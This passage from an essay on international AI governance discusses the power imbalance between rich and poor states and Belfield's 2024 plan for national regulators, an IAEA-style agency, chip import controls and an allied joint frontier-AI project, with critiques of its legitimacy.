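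The European Union has some influence because companies want to sell there, but Malawi has almost none. International bodies have not corrected this imbalance. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the rich states of the G7 had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. He writes that when governments discussed global institutions at a UN summit that year, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

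The most detailed plan for sharing the power between states comes from Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposes four institutions that would grow up over years or decades:

- National regulators would assess the risks of the largest training runs and eventually approve them in advance.
- An international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would check that each country's regulation was good enough.
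- Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would run a joint public-private project to train frontier models, which would gradually absorb competing projects.

Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. The plan relies on frontier training needing enormous numbers of chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. He says it would be less appealing if developers found ways to train frontier models with much less computing power.

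A project shared among allies would probably be more legitimate than a purely American one, because several parliaments could authorise it and each ally could object to abuse by the others. But most of humanity would still live outside the member countries. Countries that accepted inspections only because they could not otherwise buy chips would be consenting under the same kind of pressure that Buchanan and Keohane describe for weak democracies at the WTO. The project would also concentrate power, as Forethought feared any merger would, unless outsiders could inspect it and rivals could survive.

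Events since 2024 have made American leadership harder to rely on. When Belfield wrote that year that frontier AI regulation was US government policy, much of that policy rested on an executive order from President Biden, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office. An allied project based on a president's promise could end the same way. A treaty approved by each country's legislature would take longer, but it would give allies a firmer claim if Washington tried to cut them off. The treaty could also give non-members rights that don't depend on building AI themselves, such as seeing safety test results and getting notice before a model their hospitals rely on becomes unavailable.
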